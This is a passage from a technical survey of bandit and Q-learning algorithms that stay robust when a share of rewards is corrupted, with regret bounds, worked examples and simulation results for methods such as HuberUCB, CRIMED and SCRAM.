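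Niss and Tewari also state a regret bound whose main term does not depend on the gaps: 8σ√(KT log T) for K arms, plus 15 times the sum of the gaps. (The proof gives 16 where the theorem has 8.) The square root comes from the hardest gap size, which shrinks as T grows, so the condition on α requires ε to shrink too. With five arms and 10,000 rounds, the hardest gap is about 0.54σ and the condition allows contamination of up to 0.45%, or about 45 corrupt rewards. For any larger ε below one quarter, they prove a bound with an extra term proportional to T.

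### Huber's estimator and skewed rewards

Basu and colleagues assume much less about the clean rewards, requiring only that their variance is finite and known to the learner. Their algorithm, HuberUCB, uses an estimator from Huber's 1964 paper. The average minimises the sum of squared distances to the observations, whereas Huber's estimator minimises a loss that is quadratic for distances up to a cut-off β and linear beyond it. An observation's influence on the estimate therefore grows in proportion to its distance up to β, then stays constant.

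For the ten rewards with one at −20, let β = 2 and treat the other nine as exactly 1. The estimate θ balances nine upward pulls of 1 − θ against one downward pull of 2, so 9(1 − θ) = 2 and θ ≈ 0.78. A corrupt reward of −20 million would give the same estimate. A very large β turns the estimator into the average, and a very small one turns it into the median.

For clean heavy-tailed rewards, a good cut-off β is about σ√n, which grows with the number of pulls n. Under contamination, this cut-off fails because the corrupt share ε of the rewards can shift the estimate by roughly εβ. At ε = 0.01, the shift could reach about σ after 10,000 pulls and 10σ after a million. HuberUCB therefore keeps β fixed at 4σ or more.

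The guarantee also requires ε to be less than a fifth of p, where p is the probability that a clean reward lies within β/2 of its mean. Since p is at most 1, ε must be below 20%. With β = 4σ, p is at least 0.75 for every distribution with finite variance, which allows contamination of up to 15%. For Gaussian rewards the limit is about 19%.

Skewed rewards add a second permanent error. Even without contamination, Huber's estimator settles on a value that can differ from the mean by up to b = 2σ²/β. For symmetric rewards, b is zero. The gap must be large enough that

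(Δ − 2b)(p − ε) − 8βε > 0.

A larger β reduces the error from skewness but gives corrupt rewards more influence. At ε = 0.01, if we bound p using only the variance, this condition requires a gap of 1.43σ with β = 4σ, 1.19σ with β = 8σ and 1.56σ with β = 16σ. For symmetric rewards and β = 4σ, a gap of 0.43σ is enough.

When the condition holds, the expected number of pulls of a worse arm grows with log T. For small gaps, it is of order σ² log T divided by the square of the condition's left-hand side. For large gaps, it stops falling as the gap grows, much as the lower bound under contamination does. The constants are large. A simplified version of the guarantee for symmetric rewards never falls below about 3,900 pulls of each worse arm in 10,000 rounds, although Basu and colleagues describe its constants as loose.

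Recomputing Huber's estimator requires going through all of an arm's rewards, so the total running time grows with the square of the number of rounds. A faster variant, SeqHuberUCB, recomputes the estimate only when the number of observations reaches a power of two and makes a quick correction in between. It needs 17 full computations for 100,000 observations, but its regret bound is three to four times larger.

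### Matching the lower bound for Gaussian rewards

CRIMED, the algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues, works for any known ε below one half, but only for Gaussian rewards with known variance. It follows the *IMED* method of Junya Honda and Akimichi Takemura, which measures the evidence against each arm instead of adding a margin to its estimate. The index of an arm with n pulls is

n × (divergence from an arm as good as the leader) + log n,

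and the learner pulls the arm with the lowest index. The leader's divergence is zero, so its index is just the logarithm of its number of pulls. The learner returns to another arm whenever the evidence against it is weaker than that logarithm, which leads to roughly log T divided by the divergence. This is the form of the lower bound.

Agrawal and colleagues instead identify the leader by its median and use KL_ε, the smallest divergence that contamination can produce. Contamination may have raised the rival's median and lowered the leader's, so CRIMED adds the smallest distinguishable gap to the observed difference before computing the divergence.

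For example, when σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that gap is 0.28. If a rival's median is 0.72 below the leader's, CRIMED uses a gap of 1.00 and a divergence of 0.140. A leader with 1,000 pulls has an index of 6.9. A rival with 20 pulls has a lower index, 2.8 + 3.0 = 5.8, so the learner pulls the rival. At 27 pulls the rival's index is 7.1, and the learner goes back to the leader. By the time the leader has 100,000 pulls, the rival has about 54.

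If every gap exceeds the smallest distinguishable gap, the number of pulls of each worse arm divided by log T is at most 1/KL_ε in the limit. No algorithm that performs well on all such problems can do better against the worst contamination.

CRIMED's optimality describes only how fast its regret grows as T goes to infinity, and there is no useful proven bound on its regret in a run of realistic length. Agrawal and colleagues also give a bound for finite T, which replaces KL_ε with KL_ε minus a correction. With ε = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the correction at T = 100,000 is about 3.9, far larger than KL_ε, which is 0.140, so the bound gives no information. It would become informative only at values of T too large to occur in practice.

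Agrawal and colleagues expect their results to extend to other symmetric distributions with a single peak. They leave the case of skewed rewards open, because the learner would have to balance the error from contamination against the distance between a robust estimate and the mean.

### Why every arm needs early pulls

Both HuberUCB and CRIMED pull every arm a minimum number of times, however bad it looks. With clean Gaussian rewards, a learner can compensate for a small sample by widening its margin. Under contamination, no margin is wide enough if most of the rewards in the sample could be corrupt, because the adversary can then move the estimate any distance.

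Suppose a learner pulls each arm once and then relies on medians with some finite margin. With probability ε, the best arm's only reward is corrupt. The adversary can set that reward so low that the learner does not return to the arm within T rounds, and the learner then loses at least Δ in almost every round. Expected regret is therefore linear in T, at least about εΔT. More initial pulls make this failure less likely. At ε = 0.1, 13 pulls of an arm bring the probability of a corrupt majority below 1 in 10,000. The number of initial pulls has to grow with log T, because the probability of failure has to fall roughly as fast as 1/T.

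HuberUCB enforces a minimum number of pulls per arm by giving an arm an infinite index until it reaches that minimum. With Gaussian rewards and β = 4σ, the minimum in round 10,000 is about 46 pulls per arm at ε = 0.01 and 250 at ε = 0.1. For a run of 10,000 rounds, CRIMED's formula gives about 110 and 200 at the same two values of ε. At ε = 0.4 it gives about 4,800, so two arms would use up nearly the whole run. The guarantee covers any ε below one half, but it is of little practical use at rates this high.

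The two papers disagree about whether this phase is necessary. Basu and colleagues call it unavoidable for HuberUCB, because no robust estimator can give an interval with an error probability much below e⁻ⁿ from n observations. Agrawal and colleagues believe that for CRIMED it is only an artefact of their proof. The lower bound implies that even very bad arms need a number of pulls proportional to log T under the worst contamination, so the early pulls do not change the growth rate. It is unclear whether the learner has to schedule so many in advance.

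crUCB has no such phase, because the limit on the corrupt share at every moment keeps an arm's first rewards clean.

### Logarithmic regret despite a permanent error

These guarantees are consistent with the proof that a learner can never find an arm's true mean. Regret depends only on which arm the learner pulls, and choosing the right arm requires knowing the order of the means, not their exact values. An estimation error that never disappears therefore need not cause mistakes at a constant rate.

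Suppose two Gaussian arms have clean means of 1.0 and 0.5, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Even with unlimited data, corruption can place the median of the first arm's observed rewards anywhere between 0.86 and 1.14, and the second's anywhere between 0.36 and 0.64. These ranges do not overlap, so the first arm always has the higher median. If the second arm's clean mean were 0.8, its range would be 0.66 to 0.94, which overlaps the first arm's, and corruption could keep the medians in the wrong order no matter how much data the learner collected.

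By the same reasoning, the UCB calculation changes only slightly. Let U be the unavoidable bias of each arm. The best arm's index is at least its mean minus U, and a worse arm's index is at most its mean plus U plus two margins. The learner therefore pulls the worse arm only while two margins exceed the effective gap, Δ − 2U. In the example, the effective gap is 0.22 instead of 0.5, so the learner pulls the worse arm about five times as often, but the number of pulls still grows logarithmically. If U is the same for every arm, the learner can leave it out of the index, because adding a constant to all the indices does not change their order.

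Every logarithmic bound in this literature therefore assumes that the gaps exceed a threshold. The table gives each threshold for Gaussian arms, using T = 10,000 where the threshold depends on T.

| ε | CRIMED | HuberUCB, β = 4σ | crUCB, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025σ | 0.34σ | 1.2σ |
| 0.05 | 0.13σ | 1.8σ | 7.4σ |
| 0.10 | 0.28σ | 3.7σ | 20σ |

CRIMED's threshold equals the smallest distinguishable gap, so no method could lower it. The thresholds for HuberUCB and crUCB are much higher, partly because HuberUCB allows any symmetric clean distribution with finite variance and crUCB faces a stronger adversary, and partly because the proofs are loose.

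Arms whose gap from the best arm is below the detection threshold can cause linear regret, but a learner that mistakes one of them for the best arm loses at most that gap per round. Over T rounds, its total regret is at most T times the threshold, plus a logarithmic term from the clearly worse arms.

### Adding privacy

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Private and Robust Bandits*, combine contamination with *differential privacy*, which requires that changing one person's reward changes the probability of any sequence of choices by at most a factor of e^λ. A smaller λ means stronger privacy, and at λ = 0.5 the factor is 1.65. The learner receives the raw rewards, and only its choices become public.

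Their algorithm eliminates arms in batches:

1. Pull each remaining arm n times, doubling n from one batch to the next. While n is too small for a reliable estimate, pull an arm at random instead.
2. Replace every reward larger in size than a cut-off M with zero, and take the average of the current batch only.
3. Add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2M/(nλ).
4. Drop the arms whose noisy average is too far below the highest one.

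Because each reward goes into only one batch, one person affects only one estimate, and less noise is enough to hide that person's reward. The cut-off limits both how far a corrupt reward can shift the average and how much noise privacy requires. Without a cut-off, one reward could change the average by any amount, and no finite amount of noise would hide that reward. With M = 10, n = 1,024 and λ = 0.5, the scale of the noise is only 0.04.

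If the clean rewards have an average square of at most 1, cutting them off at M shifts the mean by at most 1/M, while corrupt rewards can shift it by about εM. The two errors are equal when M = 1/√ε. At ε = 0.01, this gives M = 10 and an error of 0.1 from each source, which matches the √ε limit for rewards with bounded variance. When the means may lie far from zero, the learner first uses a noisy histogram to find a rough location, then discards rewards far from it. This version works for ε below 0.133.

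For rewards of this kind, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret on the hardest problem is at least of order

√(KT) + √(KT/λ) + T√ε.

The algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and a term for the initial phase, which matters less as T grows. The regret from privacy and the regret from contamination add rather than multiply. With K = 5, T = 100,000, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the three terms are about 700, 1,000 and 10,000 before constants, so the contamination term is ten times the privacy term. If the rewards have k > 2 bounded moments, the contamination term shrinks to Tε^(1−1/k).

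The contamination term is linear in T because the bound covers every gap, including those that contamination can hide. The logarithmic bounds exclude those gaps, so they do not contradict this bound.

### Regret under a fixed corruption budget

The budget model leads to different guarantees. If the adversary can change an arm's rewards by at most C in total, it can shift the average of n pulls by at most C/n. With C = 50, the shift is at most 0.05 after 1,000 pulls and 0.005 after 10,000. Under Huber contamination, the maximum shift does not shrink with more pulls.

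A learner that knows C can add C/n to its margin. Lykouris and colleagues proved that this gives a regret bound of order (K log T + KC)/Δ. For unknown C, they designed an algorithm that runs several copies of an elimination method and picks one at random in each round. A copy picked in about one round in C encounters only about one unit of corruption in total. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it drops an arm, the faster copies drop that arm too. This algorithm has a larger regret bound, of order CK² log T / Δ, in which C multiplies the usual regret.

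*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* reduced this to K log² T / Δ + KC, where C appears only in an added term. Its algorithm keeps pulling arms that look bad, but less often and at random times, so that it can still discover an early mistake. Ignoring constants, for two arms with a gap of 0.1, T = 100,000 and C = 100, the earlier bound is about 46,000, more than the 10,000 a learner would lose by always pulling the worse arm. The new bound is about 2,900.

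Both algorithms for unknown C assume that the adversary acts before it knows which arm the learner will pull. If the learner pulls an arm in only a tenth of the rounds, at random, most of the corruption aimed at that arm has no effect. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker that sees the learner's choice first and uses its corruption budget only on the rewards it changes, so choosing arms at random gives no protection.

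If the learner knows C, it can still add C/n to its margin, and Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order K log T / Δ + KC. They also show that the KC term is unavoidable. Roughly, the attacker can make the best arm look worthless for its first C pulls, so the learner has to pull each arm more than C times.

Not knowing C weakens the guarantees much more against this attacker. Whenever the algorithm pulls the best arm, the attacker lowers the reward so that the arm looks worse than another. The algorithm then rarely pulls the best arm, so if its regret on clean data is R, the attacker needs a budget of only about R to cause linear regret. A logarithmic budget is therefore enough against an algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data. Wang and colleagues accept higher regret on clean data in exchange for robustness, and reach a bound of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. This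 bound still becomes linear in T when the budget reaches about √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) extends the results for known budgets to problems where an adversary also chooses the clean rewards. Each option is a list of d numbers, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights that can change in every round. Standard algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of the choice. If the learner picks an option 1% of the time, its observed reward is multiplied by 100, and so is any corruption an attacker adds by waiting for those rounds. Di and Gu use an estimator that avoids this amplification. For K options, they prove regret of order √(dT log K) + dC up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best rate without corruption plus the extra regret that the attack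 makes unavoidable. The best earlier bound had √(d³T) as its first term.

### When the budget grows with the number of rounds

An additive loss of order KC becomes negligible per round in the long run if C grows more slowly than T, but not if C grows in proportion to T, as it does when a constant share of the rewards is corrupt. The table gives the loss per round, KC/T, for two arms, ignoring constant factors.

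| Rounds | C = 50 | C = √T | C = 0.01T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The last column corresponds to Huber contamination at ε = 0.01 with rewards between 0 and 1. The budget bound is far too pessimistic here when gaps are large. If the clean success rates are 0.8 and 0.3, contamination of 1% cannot reverse their order, and even the ordinary UCB rule has logarithmic regret. The budget bound still allows a loss of about 0.02 per round, because a budget adversary could use all its corruption in the first 1% of rounds, when no learner could avoid losing reward. Huber contamination instead spreads the corruption over the whole run.

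This difference also explains what the learner has to know in advance. Under a fixed budget, the corrupt share of an arm's rewards falls as the learner keeps sampling, and picking rounds at random reduces the corruption in any one estimate. The learner can therefore recover without knowing C if the adversary cannot see the choice first, and C appears only in the regret bound. Under Huber contamination, a random tenth of the rewards has the same expected corrupt share as the full set, and more data do not lower it. The learner therefore needs a cap on ε, which it cannot get from the rewards alone, to decide how many early pulls to make and how much evidence justifies neglecting an arm.

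## Guarantees when rewards depend on context, combinations or states

In an ordinary bandit, the learner can't infer anything about one arm from another arm's rewards. In practice, choices are often related. For example, a patient's response to a drug depends on the dose, and a reader's interest in a headline depends on what they clicked before. A learner that knows the form of such a relation can pool data from many choices, which may recover some of the information lost to contamination.

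Suppose the mean response to a drug is w times the dose, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.1. A learner that studies each dose separately has an unavoidable bias of 0.14 at every dose. If it knows that the response is proportional to the dose, it can estimate w from patients who took a dose of 1 and multiply that estimate by 0.1 to predict the response to a dose of 0.1. The bias is then at most 0.014 at the smaller dose, but still 0.14 at a dose of 1. Two values of w that are 0.28 apart give mean responses 0.28 apart at a dose of 1 and closer together at smaller doses, so the adversary can hide the difference at every dose at once.

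### Linear contextual bandits

Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, study a general version of this problem. In a *linear contextual bandit*, each arm comes with a list of d numbers, its *context*, which can change from round to round. In online advertising, the numbers might describe the advertisement, the web page and the user. An arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in its context, and the unknown coefficients are the same for all arms and rounds. Each round has three steps:

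1. An adversary sets the contexts, and may base them on everything that has happened so far.
2. The learner sees the contexts and picks one of K arms.
3. The learner sees the arm's mean reward plus noise or, with probability ε, any number the adversary likes.

Clean regret compares the learner with the best rule for choosing an arm from the contexts.

The result depends on two scales, the standard deviation σ of the noise and the largest possible size R of a mean reward. R can be much larger than σ, for example when a few of a robot's actions are disastrous but the outcome of each action is predictable. Kapoor and colleagues had already studied contextual bandits with this kind of contamination, but their guarantee holds only when the contexts are Gaussian or similarly well spread, and its error grows with R. Chen and colleagues assume only that the contexts have a limited size, and remove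 R from the permanent part of the error.

### From choosing arms to predicting rewards

Their learner uses a method by Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin that turns a good predictor of rewards into a good bandit algorithm. The predictor does *online regression*. In each round it receives the context of the chosen arm, predicts the clean mean reward, and then receives the observed reward, which may be corrupt. Let S be the total squared difference between its predictions and the clean means over T rounds. If the predictor keeps S low for every sequence of contexts, the learner's clean regret is at most of order √(KTS). The guarantee has to cover every sequence because the contexts depend on the learner's choices and are therefore not a random sample.

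If the average squared error is e² per round, then S = e²T and the regret is of order e√K per round. Therefore, only the regression has to handle contamination.

The error e cannot shrink to zero. Chen and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example in which the context is always 1. Every clean reward is the same unknown coefficient plus Gaussian noise, so predicting it means estimating the mean of a single contaminated arm. That estimate has an unavoidable bias of order εσ, and S is at least of order ε²σ²T however long the learner runs.

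A wrong prediction loses no reward in this example because all the arms are equally good. But a linear contextual bandit can also be equivalent to an ordinary one. If arm 1 always has the context (1, 0) and arm 2 always has (0, 1), the two coefficients are the arms' means, and neither arm gives any information about the other. At ε = 0.1, contamination can hide a gap of 0.28σ between the means. The learner then loses at least 0.14σ per round in one of two problems it cannot tell apart.

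### Why standard robust regression fails

Ordinary least squares is as sensitive to extreme rewards as the average is. The usual remedy is a loss that grows more slowly than the squared error, such as the absolute error or Huber's loss. Chen and colleagues prove that no convex loss solves the problem when some contexts are rare.

In a version of their example with ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, there is one coefficient, which the learner knows only to lie between −1 and 1. Its true value is 0. The context is −1,000 in one round out of 100,000 and 1 in all the others. The adversary corrupts only common rounds, always with a reward of 1,001 (or −1,001 for some asymmetric losses). The coefficient that minimises the loss is then off by at least 0.05. An error of 0.05 in the coefficient causes an error of 0.05 in the common rounds but 50 in the rare ones. The rare rounds add 50²/100,000 = 0.025 to the average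 squared error, ten times as much as the common rounds.

A single reward from a rare round would reveal the mistake, since it would be about 50 standard deviations from the prediction. But a loss that grows slowly gives this reward too little influence to outweigh the many corrupt ones.

### Keeping the rare contexts

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SCRAM, gives every observation a weight between 0 and 1 and alternates between two steps:

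1. Keep the weights fixed, and find the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error.
2. Keep the coefficients fixed, and find the weights that minimise the same error.

The second step reduces the weight of observations that fit badly. Two conditions limit it. The total weight has to stay close to that of the clean observations, and the weighted data have to keep about 1 − ε of the contexts' original spread in every direction. (The spread in one direction is the average square of the contexts measured along it.)

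In the example, the rare rounds contribute 10 to the spread and the common rounds contribute 1. Discarding the rare rounds would remove 91% of the spread, but the condition allows a loss of only about 10%. With enough data, the clean observations satisfy the condition, because the coin corrupts a random tenth of the rounds and leaving those out removes about a tenth of the spread in each direction.

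Chen and colleagues prove that every solution at which SCRAM can stop is accurate when ε is below one third, even if it is not the best solution overall. The guarantee fails at one third because, if all the corrupt rewards follow a different linear relation, SCRAM can stop at that relation by keeping all the corrupt observations and half of the clean ones. For rates between one third and one half, Chen and colleagues use a slower method that solves a relaxed version of the whole problem at once.

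To make predictions during the run, the learner keeps one set of coefficients and compares it with SCRAM's fit to a batch of recent data. When the two give very different predictions, the learner rules out a region of possible coefficients that includes its current ones, and picks new ones from those that remain. With high probability, it never rules out the true coefficients. The number of times it rules out a region grows roughly in proportion to d, and only logarithmically with R.

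### The regret bound

With high probability, the clean regret is at most of order

εσ√(K log(1/ε)) × T, plus terms that grow more slowly than T.

This holds for any fixed ε below one half, although the constant grows as ε approaches that limit. With four arms and ε = 0.01, the first term is about 0.043σ per round before constants. The dependence on ε is optimal apart from the factor √log(1/ε), because a loss of order εσ per round is unavoidable even in an ordinary bandit. The factor √K comes from the reduction. The ordinary Gaussian case is not evidence that √K is necessary, because choosing the arm with the highest median there eventually keeps the loss per round below a bound that does not depend on the number of arms.

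The bound also holds when the mean rewards are only approximately linear. If they deviate from the linear relation by up to 0.1, the bound increases by order 0.1√K per round.

The slower-growing terms do depend on R and take a very long time to become negligible. One of them grows as T^(11/12), which is still 32% of T after a million rounds. With d = 1, R = 10σ, ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the permanent term becomes the largest only after more than 10²⁰ rounds. The theorem therefore describes the eventual loss per round but not the loss in a run of realistic length.

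### If the adversary chooses the rounds

These guarantees depend on a coin flip deciding which rounds are corrupt. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the adversary instead chooses the rounds, up to a share ε of the total. The context equals 1 in a share ε of the rounds and 0 in the rest, and the coefficient is either R or −R. Rewards at context 0 contain no information about the coefficient, and the adversary can corrupt every reward at context 1. The learner then cannot tell R from −R, and its average squared error is at least of order εR². The error therefore grows with the range of the rewards, whereas for a single Gaussian arm a malicious adversary only roughly doubles the unavoidable bias.

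The same thing happens if a coin flip determines which rounds are corrupt but the adversary can change both the recorded context and the reward. It can change some recorded zeros to ones and pair them with rewards that fit the wrong coefficient.

### Heavy tails under a corruption budget

An adversary that chooses its rounds is less harmful if its total corruption has a fixed limit. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, prove a guarantee for a corruption budget C of at least 1. The noise may have infinite variance, as long as the average of its absolute value raised to the power 1 + s is bounded, for some s between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

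d × T^(1/(1+s)) + d × T^((1−s)/(2(1+s))) × C.

With finite variance (s = 1), this bound is d√T + dC, so corruption adds a term that does not grow with T. With s = 0.5, that term becomes dT^(1/6)C, and after a million rounds each unit of corruption adds ten times as much to the bound as it does with finite variance.

The algorithm uses Huber's loss and reduces the influence of rewards whose contexts are unlike those it has seen before, because corrupting those rewards does the most damage. The proof that convex losses such as Huber's fail concerns a fixed share of corrupt rewards, while this algorithm assumes a fixed corruption budget, so the two results are compatible.

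The bound is much less useful under Huber contamination, where C grows in proportion to T. With C = 0.01T and finite variance, it allows a loss of order 0.01d per round. With s = 0.5, its second term grows as T^(7/6), faster than T, so the bound gives no information. Tani and Futami describe their algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of C, but their guarantee for unknown C uses an upper bound on C.

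### Choosing a set of arms

In some problems the learner must choose several arms at once, subject to rules about which arms can go together. *Robust Matroid Bandit Optimization* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues) studies a learner that picks m of N arms in each round and sees a separate reward for each. The permitted sets form a *matroid*, a structure in which a greedy method always finds the best set. This method goes through the arms from best to worst and adds each one unless that would break the rules. For example, a company might choose one headline, one picture and one price for an advertisement, or a network designer might choose links that connect all the computers without forming a loop.

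The ROMM algorithm combines the greedy method with the UCB rule. It calculates each arm's index from a median, trimmed mean or shorth mean, then builds the set greedily from the highest index down.

The contamination model is that of Niss and Tewari, which caps the corrupt share of each arm's rewards at every moment. If ε is small enough relative to the gaps, the regret is of order σ² log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the arms outside the best set, the same as for clean rewards. For any ε below one quarter, Tao and colleagues prove a bound of order

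σ√((N − m)mT log T) + σmεT√(log T)/(1 − 4ε).

They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √((N − m)mT) + mεT/(1 − ε) on some problem. Both bounds contain a term that is linear in T and proportional to m, so the loss from contamination adds up over the set.

The lower bound uses m separate groups of arms, and the learner must choose one arm from each. When rewards are 0 or 1, contamination can hide a gap of ε/(1 − ε) in each group. At ε = 0.1, this can force the learner to lose about 0.056 per round with one group and about 0.56 with ten. Data from one group cannot correct a mistake in another, because the rules on which arms may be combined do not link the arms' means.

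Tao and colleagues describe a sharp change from logarithmic to linear regret when ε reaches the size of the smallest gap. Their proofs do not establish exactly where this change occurs. The logarithmic guarantee requires ε to be below a limit that shrinks as √(log T) grows, so for any fixed ε and gaps, it stops applying once T is large enough. The lower bound has no √(log T) factor.

The guarantee for the median also needs a stronger assumption than Tao and colleagues state. They assume only that rewards are sub-Gaussian, but the guarantee fails when an arm's median differs from its mean, as it usually does for 0/1 rewards.

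### Decisions over several steps

In the problems so far, a choice does not change the rewards available later. In *reinforcement learning*, each action also affects the learner's next *state*, such as a robot's position. *Q-learning* keeps a table of estimates, for each state and action, of the total future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action towards the observed reward plus γ times the highest entry for the next state, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the learner plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. This *planning horizon* is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

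Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, apply Huber contamination to the rewards. Their learner treats each pair of a state and an action much like an arm:

1. Add the new reward to the record for that pair.
2. Calculate a trimmed mean. Half of the record sets the upper and lower cut-offs, and the learner averages the rewards in the other half that lie between them.
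3. If the result lies outside the range expected for a good estimate, replace it with 0.
4. Use the result instead of the observed reward to update the table.

The third step is necessary because the trimmed mean can occasionally be far off. Without this step, one enormous value would spread through the table, since each entry depends on others.

The clean rewards need only a finite variance. Let σ be an upper bound on both their standard deviation and the size of their means, and let λ be the share of steps in which the learner visits the least-visited pair. The largest error in the table is then at most of order

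σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)),

plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order σ√ε/(1 − γ).

The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), multiplies the bias of a single arm even with one state and one action, because the total future reward is then the mean reward divided by 1 − γ. At ε = 0.1, contamination can make two mean rewards 0.71σ apart look the same. With γ = 0.9, the corresponding totals are 7.1σ apart.

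Despite an error in the table, the learner picks the best action if that action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than twice the error.

If the clean rewards have no noise, the permanent error disappears. All clean rewards for a given pair are then equal, so the median of the pair's observed rewards is exactly right once most of them are clean. Maity and Mitra also give a version that does not need σ, in which the accepted range grows over time. Both versions need λ and an upper bound on ε.

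### Rarely visited states

The two bounds of Maity and Mitra differ by a factor of 1/λ, which is 100 if the learner visits some state-action pair in only 1% of steps. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* removes this factor. Its learner keeps the Q-table fixed while it collects a large batch of data, then updates every entry once using robust averages from that batch. The permanent error from corrupt rewards falls to order σ√ε/(1 − γ), which matches the lower bound.

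Visiting a pair rarely does not increase its permanent error, because the coin corrupts the same expected share of rewards for every pair. An adversary that could choose when to act might concentrate its corruption on the rarely visited pairs, as in the example with rare contexts.

With 100 equally common pairs, γ = 0.9 and a 5% probability of failure, the theorem requires about 64 million observations, divided into 360 batches. The model allows any contamination rate ε below one half, but the trimming rule fails above about 4%, because its lower cut-off would exceed its upper one.

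### When the observed states are corrupt too

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* adds a second coin that determines whether the observed next state is replaced with any other state. If reward and state corruption each have probability ε, the permanent error is at most of order the larger of σ√ε/(1 − γ) and σε/(1 − γ)². The table gives both terms in units of σ, without constant factors.

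| γ | ε | Error from corrupt rewards | Error from corrupt states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |

The state term is proportional to ε instead of √ε because the values in the learner's table have a known range, which limits the error a false state can cause. But that range grows with the horizon, and the error builds up over future steps, so the term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². In the last row, the state term is as large as the largest possible true value, so the bound is uninformative.

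An example shows that false states can do damage on this scale. One state gives a reward of 1 in every step. A second gives 0, and the learner can never leave it. In problem A, the learner stays in the first state forever, so that state has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. In problem B, the learner falls into the second state with probability 1/99 in each step, so the first state has a value of only 50. With ε = 0.01, the adversary makes every corrupt observation show a fall in problem A and no fall in problem B. In both problems the learner sees a fall 1% of the time, so it cannot tell a value of 100 from a value of 50. Taking the median of the rewards does not help, because they have no noise.

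This example, like the theorem, assumes that each observation's starting state is drawn independently. In one continuous run where the learner always sees its current state correctly, false reports of the next state would do little harm, because the learner could wait one step to find out where it really went.

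## Simulations, attacks and records of real corrupted feedback

The guarantees hold for every contaminating distribution, but a simulation has to use a particular one. The main simulations of contaminated bandits made these choices:

| Work | Clean rewards | ε | Corrupt rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Gaussian | 1% | Mild, distant or heavy-tailed |
| Basu and colleagues | 0/1, Student's t, Pareto | 0, 3% and 5% | Favour the worse arms, mostly with huge outliers |
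| Niss and Tewari | Ratings from 0 to 10 | 0, 5% and 10% | Random values that favour the worse arms |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Mostly Gaussian, some with means from real data | Mostly 10% | Random values that leave the best arm in first place |

### Distant outliers

Agrawal and colleagues simulated the three Gaussian arms with clean means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Each run had 10,000 rounds, and they repeated it 100 times for each of three kinds of corruption:

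| Setting | Corrupt rewards of arms 1 and 2 | Corrupt rewards of arm 3 | Observed means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Gaussian, centred on 1 | Gaussian, centred on 0.8 | Right order |
| Severe | Gaussian, centred on 10 | Gaussian, centred on −20 | Wrong order |
| Heavy-tailed | Cauchy, centred on 10 | Cauchy, centred on −20 | Do not exist |

They compared CRIMED with IMED, the method it builds on, which uses averages and assumes clean rewards. IMED's regret grew linearly in the severe and heavy-tailed settings, while CRIMED's grew logarithmically in all three. CRIMED also had lower regret than the robust UCB algorithm of Basu and colleagues. Heavy tails in the corrupt rewards made no significant difference to the results, as expected with a median, which depends only on whether each reward falls above or below it.

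The severe outliers shift the medians about as far as contamination can, but at ε = 0.01 that is only 0.006 per arm, while the gaps between arms are 0.1. They also cause little loss of information, because they are easy to discard. According to the Gaussian lower bound, the worst contamination would raise the minimum number of pulls of arm 2 from 50 log T to about 78 log T. The simulation therefore shows that CRIMED can withstand outliers that make an average unreliable, but it does not test CRIMED against the hardest contamination.

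Agrawal and colleagues also tested a version of CRIMED that starts with one pull per arm instead of about 110. Its regret was similar, though somewhat lower, which supports their view that only the proof needs so many early pulls. But a hundred repetitions are too few to measure the rare failures that early pulls prevent. In this experiment, those failures would add only about 10 to the average regret.

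### Gaps that contamination can hide

Basu and colleagues compared HuberUCB with two algorithms designed for heavy tails but not contamination, and with Exp3, an algorithm for rewards that an adversary chooses. They ran each experiment 100 times. All the algorithms had logarithmic regret on clean rewards. At contamination rates of 3% and 5%, they report that HuberUCB and its faster variant had logarithmic regret after a short linear phase of forced pulls, while the others had linear regret.

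Two of the three experiments used gaps smaller than contamination can hide. In the first, the rewards are 0 or 1:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success rate | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Share of ones among corrupt rewards | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Observed success rate at ε = 0.03 | 0.127 | 0.971 | 0.960 |

At ε = 0.03, contamination can hide a gap of up to 0.031, and the best two arms are only 0.02 apart. The same observed rates would arise if arm 2 had a clean rate of 0.99 and arm 3 a clean rate of 0.97, with ones making up 35% of arm 2's corrupt rewards and 65% of arm 3's. A learner that sees only the rewards cannot have logarithmic regret in both cases.

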